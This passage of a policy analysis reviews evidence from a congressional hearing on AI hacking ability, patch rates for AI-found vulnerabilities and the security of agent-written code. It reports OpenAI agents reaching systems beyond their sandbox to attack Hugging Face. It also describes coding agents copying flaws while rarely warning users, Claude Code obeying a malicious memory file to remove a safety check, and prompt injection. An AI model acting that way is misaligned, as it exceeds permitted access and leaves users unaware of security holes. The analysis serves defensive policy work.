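AISI found a break from the earlier trend using another kind of measurement, the **time horizon**. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete at a given success rate. AISI uses an 80% success rate and hacking tasks of up to 12 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI did not know whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

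Whether a model is "on trend" therefore depends on when the trend was estimated. A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. An official who relied on the November estimate would have been badly behind by April even if they had ignored no evidence.

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, takes a position between Meserole's and Epoch AI's. It places a notable jump at Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and treats Mythos as part of an accelerating trend. This view fits AISI's revisions fairly well.

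On balance, Meserole was right about the direction but too confident about the pace. By the start of 2026, a careful reader of the public evidence could have expected models to attack weak networks on their own soon, though probably not until after April. That reader would have had little warning of how much models would improve at building exploits.

### Saturated tests and missing defenders

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The maximum is often below 100%, because some tasks contain mistakes or have no solution. Saturation makes models look closer in ability than they are. According to Epoch AI, this is one reason people at first thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at hacking, since many early comparisons used nearly saturated tests. Another reason was that some tests used an earlier, weaker version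 of Mythos.

The same problem affects time horizons. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process per task, which lowers scores. Without the limit, AISI could not calculate a horizon. Its tests could show that Mythos was above the old trend, but not by how much.

Testers respond by writing harder tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google's browser software that runs JavaScript. It scored 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned from public accounts of the older ones. If it had, the 100% score overstated its ability as well as failing to show its limits.

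noze also gives a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting when they attacked Hugging Face. That sounds far from saturated. But the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its vulnerabilities allow the required kind of attack in the default setting. If OpenAI used that setting, the model had already solved about two-thirds of the tasks that can be solved.

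Most of these tests also leave out the people and software that would try to stop an attack. In "The Last Ones", the agent starts with access to the network. AISI noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and that setting off alerts did not count against the agent. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

How much the missing defenders matter depends on the target. A large bank has staff watching its network around the clock, so a test on a network with no defenders is weak evidence of how an attack there would go. A small water district may have nobody watching at night, which makes the test more realistic for it, although the attacker would still have to get into the network first.

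The security-testing company Irregular measured one of the missing skills, evasion (avoiding detection). Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 94% and 85%. Astra scored 52% for evasion, against 51% for Sol. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Because attack scores had reached the tests' maximum while evasion had hardly changed, an average of the scores would be a poor measure of the danger to a company with good monitoring.

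### Measurements since the hearing

AISI has since built harder networks with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to take over the network. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had done so in every completed run, with no human help.

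GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 notes that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A member of the public could not expect the same result from the version on sale. But the test resolves one doubt about the earlier networks, which was that a model might have succeeded only because the designers had left it a path to find.

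In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC described this as a departure from the trend. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the agency's advice that organisations should reassess their resilience now. The jump from no successes to twelve out of twelve may exaggerate the change, for the same reason as with the 32-step attack. The change was still remarkably fast, since in April the best model could finish a much easier network in only three of ten attempts.

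METR measures software work more broadly and defines its main time horizon by a 50% success rate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' abilities in AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. They added tasks that take people far longer than those in METR's original set, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AISI had earlier put METR's doubling time at 4.2 months, using an 80% success rate.

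The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently too long or too short, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

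Models did worse on tasks where success is harder to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Success at hacking is usually easy to check, because an exploit either works or does not. That makes it easier to train models to hack, and is a reason to expect their hacking ability to keep pace with their coding ability.

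Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about research inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These gaps are a serious reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a model can do in an ordinary workplace. They matter less for whether hacking ability is improving faster than before, since a measure that is consistently too high can still show a change in pace.

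Meserole told the subcommittee that the "same trendlines" would continue. There is now some evidence that the trend had already become steeper before he spoke. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so Congress can follow the published scores but cannot check METR's explanation of why they are rising faster.

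## Counts of software flaws found and fixed

Cable told the subcommittee in written testimony that Anthropic had disclosed over 1,500 vulnerabilities via Mythos in software that people use, and that only 6% had a fix by May 22, 2026. He cited this as evidence that patching would not be enough.

The figure comes from a web page where Anthropic tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. Anthropic overwrites the page with each update, but *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the May wording. At that point, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6.1%. Cable therefore quoted the page correctly, although Anthropic now states on the page that the totals include flaws found by other Claude models as well as Mythos.

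### From suspected flaw to installed fix

A candidate is a crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model has found and nobody has checked. Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates and rate how serious the real ones are. The firms or Anthropic then report the real flaws to the software's maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after its code. Anthropic also sends unchecked candidates to maintainers who ask for them.

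The Decoder reproduced the full set of counts for May, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest ones on November 2.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
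| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | no count | no count |

The fix rate had doubled to about 12% by November. But the number of reported flaws without a known fix had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because reports arrived faster than patches.

Some press coverage compared the 97 patches with the wrong total. The Decoder compared them with all 23,019 candidates, most of which nobody had checked or reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compared them with more than 10,000 serious flaws. Glasswing's partners had found most of those in their own software, and Anthropic's page does not track whether they were fixed. Cable's comparison was better, since maintainers cannot be expected to fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

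Even so, his figure mixes serious flaws with minor ones. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on the same day as the May counts, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had patched 75 (14%). Only 22 patches were for the other thousand or so reports, which suggests that maintainers were dealing with the worst flaws first. The total also includes reports that nobody had checked, and any false alarms among them would not need a patch.

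### What an early fix rate can show

A fix rate taken a few weeks into a programme depends heavily on how old the reports are. Suppose that Anthropic sent its reports evenly over T days, and that maintainers were equally likely to fix any remaining flaw on any day, taking τ days on average. The chance that they have fixed a flaw reported a days ago is then 1 − e^(−a/τ). Averaging this over all ages from 0 to T gives:

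share fixed = 1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

May 22 was 45 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. With T = 45 and τ = 360, the formula gives 6%, the same as Cable's figure. Yet under these assumptions, maintainers would fix half of any batch of reports within about 250 days and eventually fix them all. If every repair took exactly 90 days, the rate on day 45 would be zero, but by day 135 maintainers would have fixed every flaw reported up to day 45. The rate could also be 6% if maintainers fixed a few flaws immediately and never fixed the rest.

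These assumptions are illustrative, and real reports arrived less evenly. But the example shows that Cable could not have known from the May figure how many of the flaws would stay unfixed.

In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Later counts are more informative because by early September the 90 days had passed for every report in the May total. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's page then listed 421 patches. Even if all of them were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only 26% of those flaws. The same calculation with November's 629 patches gives at most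 39%.

These ceilings are somewhat too low if the May total included many duplicates and false alarms, or if Anthropic missed many unannounced patches. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its November totals, which also makes the newer fix rate look a little better compared with the old one. Even if a quarter of the May reports did not belong in the count, the November ceiling would be only about 53%. Cable's figure came too early to prove his point, but the later evidence mostly supports him.

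The formula also casts doubt on the average time to patch a serious flaw, which Anthropic's May update puts at two weeks. With τ = 14, the formula predicts that maintainers would have fixed 70% of the serious flaws by day 45, but they had fixed 14%. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the average. If it counted only finished repairs, the average would be too short, because it would leave out slow repairs that were still under way.

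Repair is much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its scanning product, had used an ordinary model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It did not say how many they had found, so their fix rate cannot be compared with Cable's. The difference in speed still suggests that people and organisation are the main obstacle to repair. Several open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

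### How far to trust the counts

The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches "weird". On June 8, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since attackers could use them. To let outsiders partly check its findings, it keeps a public ledger that lists each one first as a hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes those details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the ledger. This can reveal later changes to a finding, but not whether the flaw was real or whether anyone fixed it.

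Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared the ledger with the headline counts. In September, the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, less than half of the 421 on the dashboard. In June, VulnCheck had found 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, although Anthropic had claimed 88 public advisories. Garrity suspected that AI had helped to compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which can happen when flaws wait in a long queue to be reported.

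There is more disagreement about how serious the flaws are. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The outside firms' ratings were much closer to Claude's, matching exactly in 88% of cases. But of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms rated only 170 critical and most of the others high.

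Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers apply rules specific to their project, which Claude doesn't have. That is plausible, since a maintainer may know, for example, that the faulty code runs only on files the user already trusts. But it also means that Anthropic's totals for "high or critical" flaws probably overstate the danger, because they use Claude's rating for every flaw nobody has reviewed.

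### Firefox, curl and whether finds will level off

Cable said it was an open question whether each new model would find many more flaws or the number would level off. He said the evidence was mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos after finding 22 with the earlier Opus 4.6, while Curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, had reported just one.

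The Firefox count is unusually well documented. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources. The monthly figures for all of 2025 add up to only 258 on Mozilla's chart, which Willison reproduced.

The high rating on these 180 flaws did not mean that an attacker could take over the browser with any one of them alone. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what hostile code can reach, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. Mozilla rates a flaw by the kind of crash it causes and generally does not build an exploit to check whether the flaw can be used in an attack, which leaves more time for repairs.

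The rise from 22 to 271 flaws reflects changes in Mozilla's methods as well as the difference between two models. Mozilla wrote that it had "dramatically improved" its techniques over the same few months. After Anthropic sent the first flaws in February, Mozilla built a harness that ran many copies of a model to search individual files and write test cases proving each flaw. It also built a surrounding system to remove duplicates and pass flaws to the right engineers. A better model then made the whole system work better. Running Opus 4.6 in the April system would probably have uncovered more than 22 flaws.

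Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, started with five findings from Mythos. Garrity recounts that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Curl is a much smaller program than Firefox and should have fewer flaws to find, so the gap between 271 and one overstates the difference between the two results. Still, the curl result shows that a strong model can search important software and find very little.

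Mozilla argued in *The zero-days are numbered* that "the defects are finite" and that developers would soon be able to find them all. It reasoned that developers design software like Firefox in parts that people can understand, and that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws Mythos had found. If so, better models should speed up the search without uncovering endless new kinds of flaw.

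Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them rated high, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had then found 81 more that nobody had disclosed. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes.

The figure of 271 covers only flaws found with Mythos, while the 167 covers every published flaw in one release, so the fall between them is not good evidence that a plateau has begun. Mozilla has also changed how it publishes flaws. It used to group many flaws found by its own staff under one entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In Firefox 150, three such entries covered 316 flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that each flaw now gets its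 own advisory and that Firefox has followed a faster release cycle since September. More frequent releases would each contain fewer fixes even if Mozilla were still finding flaws at the same rate.

A better test would be to have two models search the same code separately and count the flaws that both find. A large overlap would suggest that few are left. OpenAI's count of 81 cannot be used this way because it includes only new flaws. Developers also keep adding code that contains flaws, so searches of a program could keep finding flaws after all the old ones had been found.

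### The gap between a patch and its installation

The last row of the table matters most to a hospital or water utility because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix.

AI makes the patch gap more dangerous because it can speed up finding a flaw from its patch and writing an exploit for it. Antipov (2026) reported in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla had found signs that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 could do this with Firefox patches. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private until most users have updated, but the changed code is still visible.

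Releasing fixes more often helps Firefox users, but it would help less with wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The maintainers have patched the library, but each device maker still has to put the new version into its product and get it to customers.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, thought that the technology favoured defenders as long as they could patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. That condition is hard to meet for much of the equipment in critical infrastructure. The number of patches is also growing. Anthropic noted that a recent release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, contained over five times as many as usual. A utility that tests every update before installing it will fall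 further behind unless it can test faster or decide which updates can wait.

### Faster repair: Google's four steps

Joyce told the subcommittee that defenders must "close the exploit window entirely". For the water utility with the faulty remote-access program, her continuous four-step cycle would go roughly like this:

1. **Prepare.** AI agents map the utility's network and behave like attackers to see what they can reach. If nobody outside can reach the remote-access program, the flaw is less urgent.
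2. **Scan and prioritise.** Other agents look for flaws in the code and compare them with current intelligence about attacks and with what each system does. A flaw that opens the pump controls comes before one in the staff newsletter.
3. **Remediate.** Google's CodeMender agent writes a patch, tests it and applies it.
4. **Monitor.** Agents watch the running network for suspicious behaviour, since scanning code cannot stop an attack that is already using an unknown flaw.

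The first two steps fit the evidence on severity well. If maintainers rate far fewer flaws as serious than Claude does, an organisation that treats every alarming report as an emergency will waste much of its time. Knowing which flaws an attacker can reach should help a small utility more than a longer list of flaws.

The evidence for the third step is weaker. Joyce wrote that CodeMender removes the "human bottleneck", but her testimony contains no figures on how many of its patches were correct or how much time they saved. Mozilla had one of the best results with AI, but it still needed more than 100 people to contribute code and others to review, test and release that code. Its engineers wrote that every bug "requires care and attention to properly fix". In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security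 could scan with a newer Mythos model, but a person must still approve every patch.

That caution is reasonable because a patch can fix the flaw but break something else, and a pump that stops working may do more harm than the flaw would have. Automatic repair makes most sense where good tests would catch such a mistake and the owner can quickly restore the old version, but many older control systems have neither good tests nor a quick way to go back.

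Another limit is that the utility in the example bought its program and probably has no access to the source code, so CodeMender could not rewrite it there. The software company would have to run CodeMender, and the utility would still have to install the corrected version. For most operators of critical infrastructure, Google's cycle is mainly a way to find exposed systems, decide what to update first and notice intruders.

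### Removing whole classes of flaw

Cable wanted to reduce the number of patches needed. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent two of the most common mistakes in older languages like C and C++. One is running past the limits of a block of memory, as in a buffer overflow. The other is "use after free", where a program keeps using memory it has already released, which may now hold something else. Rust's rules about which part of a program owns a piece of data prevent most uses after free before the program runs.

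About two-thirds of the CVE records listed on Anthropic's dashboard in November were for memory errors of these two kinds, which supports this approach. The proportion may be lower in software generally, because Anthropic chose which projects to scan and because memory errors often cause crashes, which make them easy to confirm.

Programmers could still make the mistakes in the other third if they switched to Rust. These include login bypasses, injected database commands and the wolfSSL flaw that allowed forged certificates. The list also includes a use-after-free error in a Rust file from Suricata, a network-monitoring program. Such memory errors remain possible where programmers turn off some of Rust's checks or connect it to code in another language.

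Mozilla helped to pioneer Rust but still had hundreds of flaws to fix in April, and it wrote that it could not "afford to stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code". It also provided the best evidence for secure by design, from a change that did not involve a new language. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which parts of the browser build objects. Instead of fixing each case, Mozilla locked the templates by default, which also protected the browser from flaws that nobody had found yet. Mozilla later saw in its logs that the AI harness had tried this kind of escape many times and failed because of the change.

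Cable argued that AI has removed the main objection to rewriting old code, its cost. He testified that work that once took years and millions of dollars now takes weeks and thousands of dollars, but gave no example or source. He also pointed to TRACTOR, a DARPA research programme that aims to translate C code into Rust automatically, but cited no results from it.

Translating the code may well be easier than checking that the new version behaves like the old one. It has to match in every way that other programs rely on, including some that nobody wrote down. A mistake in translation could also introduce a flaw that the old program never had. An AI rewrite could already be worthwhile for a small library with thorough tests. For a browser or an operating system, replacing the most exposed parts first seems more realistic.

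The water utility would also need one large, probably disruptive update to get the rewritten program, but fewer urgent updates afterwards. Joyce's remedy would therefore still be needed alongside Cable's during the years when old code remains in use, and it would be easier to carry out if there were fewer flaws to repair.

### Who would pay for open-source repairs

Customers can press commercial software companies to fix flaws, but much open-source software has no paying customers. Cable asked Congress to set up and fund a non-profit initiative costing several billion dollars. It would pay for large security rewrites and routine maintenance of critical projects, and help find new maintainers. Where necessary, it would sponsor a fork, which is a copy of a project that other people develop separately.

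Private funding is much smaller so far. Anthropic reported $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations, and in August it announced another $35 million in Claude credits. Some of the grants are meant to make projects resistant to whole classes of attack, as Cable wants. But the credits are worth less than 2% of even a $2 billion programme, and volunteers can't use them as income. They pay for more scanning and draft patches, but projects lack people with time to review the results.

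Public funding suits the problem because everyone benefits from a safer library, whether or not they helped pay for it. Cable did not break down the cost or explain who would choose the projects. Forks are risky because users who stay with the original would not get the fixes, and two teams would have to maintain similar code. Paying existing maintainers, where they are willing, avoids both problems.

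Cable also urged the committee to pass the Securing Open Source Software Act. He said it would build expertise in government and help CISA work with open-source developers. That could help the government decide which projects need attention first, but paying for the rewrites would require the separate programme he proposed.

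## Tests and company figures on AI-written code

Rewriting old software makes it safer only if the new code has fewer flaws than the code it replaces. Cable told the subcommittee that code written by coding agents is more secure per line than code written by people, but that agents write so much of it that they add more flaws in total than human reviewers can catch. He gave no source for the per-line comparison. He also argued that agents follow security instructions better than most people, so with good guidance they could make software safer overall.

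### How BaxBench works

Cable's main academic evidence was *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can write the server programs behind websites and apps. These programs are directly exposed to the internet, so attackers can easily reach any flaws in them. *BaxBench* has 392 tasks, made by combining 28 program descriptions with 14 programming frameworks.

If the task were the program behind a water utility's billing page, the model would get a description of what the program should do and write all of it. The testers would then check that a customer can log in and see a bill. Next they would attack the program, for example by typing a database command into the name field (SQL injection) or requesting a file outside the folder the program is meant to use. They would also check whether it stores passwords unprotected. The attacks, which security experts wrote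 in advance for each description, run automatically.

A program passes *BaxBench* only if it works and every attack on it fails. The headline figure on the benchmark's website is the share of programs that are "either incorrect or contain a security vulnerability", which was 62% for the best model in 2025. By June 2026, less than a year and a half later, it was around a third for the best coding models, according to Cable's written statement.

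Cable's written phrase, "security or correctness issues", describes this measure accurately. In his spoken remarks, he said that the models introduce vulnerabilities about a third of the time, which the headline figure does not show. If 20 programs out of 100 do not work and another 13 work but can be successfully attacked, a third of them have a problem, but the testers have shown only 13 working programs to be vulnerable.

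The spoken version may still be close to the truth for some models. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports BaxBench runs from this autumn. In a run with one framework and no security guidance, 26 of the 28 programs worked, and 17 of those resisted every attack. The other nine working programs, 32% of the total, had a security hole, though 28 programs are too few for a precise rate.

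BaxBench can make models look either safer or more dangerous than they are. It finds only the flaws that somebody wrote an attack for, so a program that passes may have others. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had a model write new attacks for the same tasks and found that these matched or outdid the experts' attacks. On the other hand, security matters in every BaxBench task, whereas a script that draws a chart for an internal report offers fewer chances to make a dangerous mistake.

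### Flaws that agents copy from existing code

Programmers mostly add to existing software, and agents do much worse on some tests of this kind of work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent on their benchmark SusVibes and found that on average less than 10% of the solutions were secure. The security company Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard on the same tasks, the *Agent Security League*. By the end of May, the best agents there produced working code 84.9% of the time, but the best score for secure code was 24%. A later snapshot from the software company Uvik gives a best score of 29%, for the coding tool Cursor with Claude Fable 5.

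The best agents get security right two-thirds of the time or less than a third of the time, depending on the benchmark. Neither figure measures how often agents write flawed code in ordinary work, because the testers chose the tasks.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found one reason why existing software is harder for coding agents. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred, removed the code and asked agents to write it again. Each task had one version in which similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, and another in which it contained the same kind of mistake. In the second version, the share of secure solutions was lower by an average of 35 percentage points across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

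The company that makes the utility's remote-access program could easily run into this. The program's username field has no length check. If a programmer asks an agent to add a field for a second username, the agent will probably look at how the first one works and may leave out the check again.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. But they rarely warned the user without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 12% of its flawed solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents usually answered that they were following similar code in the project.

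The effect was much smaller when the agents did not need to use the surrounding code. In 96 tasks adapted from AutoBaxBuilder's new benchmark, the agents wrote a separate server program alongside other finished ones. Compared with having no other programs present, insecure ones lowered the share of the agents' programs that were both working and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

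These experiments are strong evidence about cause because the researchers changed only the security of the nearby code. They are weaker evidence of how often the effect occurs, since the researchers picked places where a mistake was possible and similar code existed. They also support Cable's worry in a way he did not mention, because if agents copy flaws, each flaw that goes unnoticed can be copied into new code.

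### Corridor's 13% and 60%

Cable said that, in Corridor's own data, about 13% of the code changes agents made contained vulnerabilities, and that giving agents specific security information at the planning stage reduced vulnerabilities by 60% across Corridor's customers.

His testimony does not include the number of changes, the models, the programming languages, how serious the flaws were, or who or what identified them. If Corridor's own scanner identified them, the 13% includes its false alarms and leaves out whatever it missed.

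The 13% figure should also be compared with the rate for changes people made to the same software. If people introduced flaws in 20% of similar changes, agents would be an improvement. This comparison is especially important because Cable claims that agents do better per line, and Corridor may well have the data for it. The changes would have to be similar in size, because an agent working for an hour can produce a much larger change than a person would normally submit at once.

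The 60% figure lacks a comparison of the same tasks with and without Corridor's guidance. Flaws in a customer's code might also have fallen because the customer switched to a newer model. If the tool that supplies the guidance also counts the flaws, agents may improve more at avoiding the flaws it looks for than at avoiding others.

Corridor had an obvious interest in both figures, since the first makes the problem look serious and the second makes its product look effective. The figures may still be right, but they would be much more convincing if Corridor switched off its guidance for a random selection of tasks and had outsiders look for flaws without knowing which tasks had received it.

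Published research makes Corridor's 13% figure plausible. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study that Cable cited, includes 203 Python tasks from people's real sessions with coding agents. In 22 of them, or 11%, the change introduced at least one new problem that an automatic scanner could detect. The changes introduced 53 such problems in total and removed 21. The closeness of the 11% and 13% figures may be partly luck, because these scanners miss some flaws and raise false alarms.

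The same study tested models on harmless-looking requests found by a process that searched for ones likely to produce flawed code. Models wrote flawed code 23% of the time, even when the researchers asked for secure code and told them which weaknesses to avoid. Because the requests were selected this way, 23% is not a typical rate.

Einstein and colleagues then had a program repeatedly revise the models' standing instructions based on the scanner's reports. This cut the rate of flaws by up to 48%, with almost no loss in how often the code worked. Cable was right that academic work had found a benefit from carefully optimised guidance, but his 60% is higher than the best result in the study he cited. The study also used the same scanner to improve the instructions and to score the results.

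Other tests give mixed results for guidance:

- In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, giving models a relevant set of security requirements worked about as well as BaxBench's most specific reminder, which lists the flaws that the testers will look for.
- Zhao and colleagues found that hints about likely weaknesses added only about 3 percentage points of security and lowered the share of working code by as much as 7.
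- Sun and colleagues found that a one-sentence reminder to follow good security practice helped every agent. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote secure code every time when the nearby code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was not.

*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) helps explain why project-specific guidance might work better than a general reminder. Agents exploring a project found the relevant safeguard in only 27 to 36% of runs, largely because they searched for code related to the feature they were building. Only 9% of their searches mentioned security. A product that shows the agent the safeguard would solve that problem, but when the researchers supplied such information, the number of safeguards that models ignored or misused doubled, from 10.7 to 21.3 per 100 attempts.

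There is also some reason to doubt that planning is the most important stage. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs in *SecureVibe* (2026), security correlated with planning for the relevant threat (0.29), but more strongly with writing a protection into the code (0.47). These are only correlations, and good planning may lead to better protections.

Given all this, Corridor's guidance probably helps. Some customers may see a 60% reduction, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is typical.

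### How much more code there is

Cable said that GitHub had reported a fourteenfold increase in code committed in 2026 compared with 2025. His footnote cites a social-media post from April 3, when only a quarter of the year had passed, so the figure must be either a projection for all of 2026 or a comparison of recent activity with activity in 2025. Cable presented it as if the increase had already happened.

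It may also be a poor measure of the amount of code. Programmers save their work to GitHub in commits, which can contain one changed line or thousands. Agents may commit more often than people do, and much of what they save will be experiments that nobody else runs.

The other figure, that AI generates 75% of new code at Google, comes from the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Sun and colleagues trace it to his post about Google's cloud conference in April. It describes the present, but it is a share, not a growth rate. If Google's engineers still wrote as much code themselves as before, a 75% share would mean four times as much code in total, but if AI had only taken over typing they used to do, the total might not have changed. Google also sells AI coding tools and did not explain with this figure how it counts code that a person and a model wrote together.

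The amount of code matters because the total number of flaws is the number per line multiplied by the number of lines. Cable gave no number, so the table uses an illustrative assumption that agents make half as many security mistakes per line as people.

| | Flaws per line | Amount of code | Total flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before coding agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourteen times the code | 0.5 | 14 | 7 |
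| Fourteen times the code, with a 60% reduction | 0.2 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Four times the code | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Four times the code, with a 60% reduction | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

Cable is right that agents can be more careful than people and still leave seven times as many flaws. With fourteen times the code, the number of flaws per line would have to fall by 93% to keep the total where it was, and Corridor's claimed reduction falls well short of that. With four times the code, the same reduction would leave slightly fewer flaws than before. Whether guidance can solve the problem therefore depends mostly on how much the amount of code grows, and Cable's evidence was weakest on that point.

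The totals also include all code, whatever its use. A small increase in flawed code that controls pumps could do far more harm than fourteen times as many abandoned experiments. The growth in code that organisations put into use would be a better figure for Congress.

### The coding agent as a way in

An agent can also endanger the organisation that uses it, even if it writes perfect code. In a brief published the day before the hearing, the Frontier Model Forum divided agent security into four layers: the model, the harness, the execution environment (the computer or restricted space where the agent runs) and the outside tools the agent can use. Meserole described these layers to the subcommittee.

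The model can fail by following instructions hidden in something it reads, an attack called prompt injection. The harness can pass on bad instructions through the files where it keeps notes and rules between sessions. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) tested malicious files of this kind and found only a small, inconsistent effect on the security of the code the agents wrote. In one case, though, Claude Code followed a file's instruction to leave out a safety check, and openly reported doing so.

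Failures in the execution environment let an agent access systems it was not supposed to, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Tools add risk because they let the agent change things elsewhere and because criminals can tamper with the tools, as in the UNC6780 compromises.

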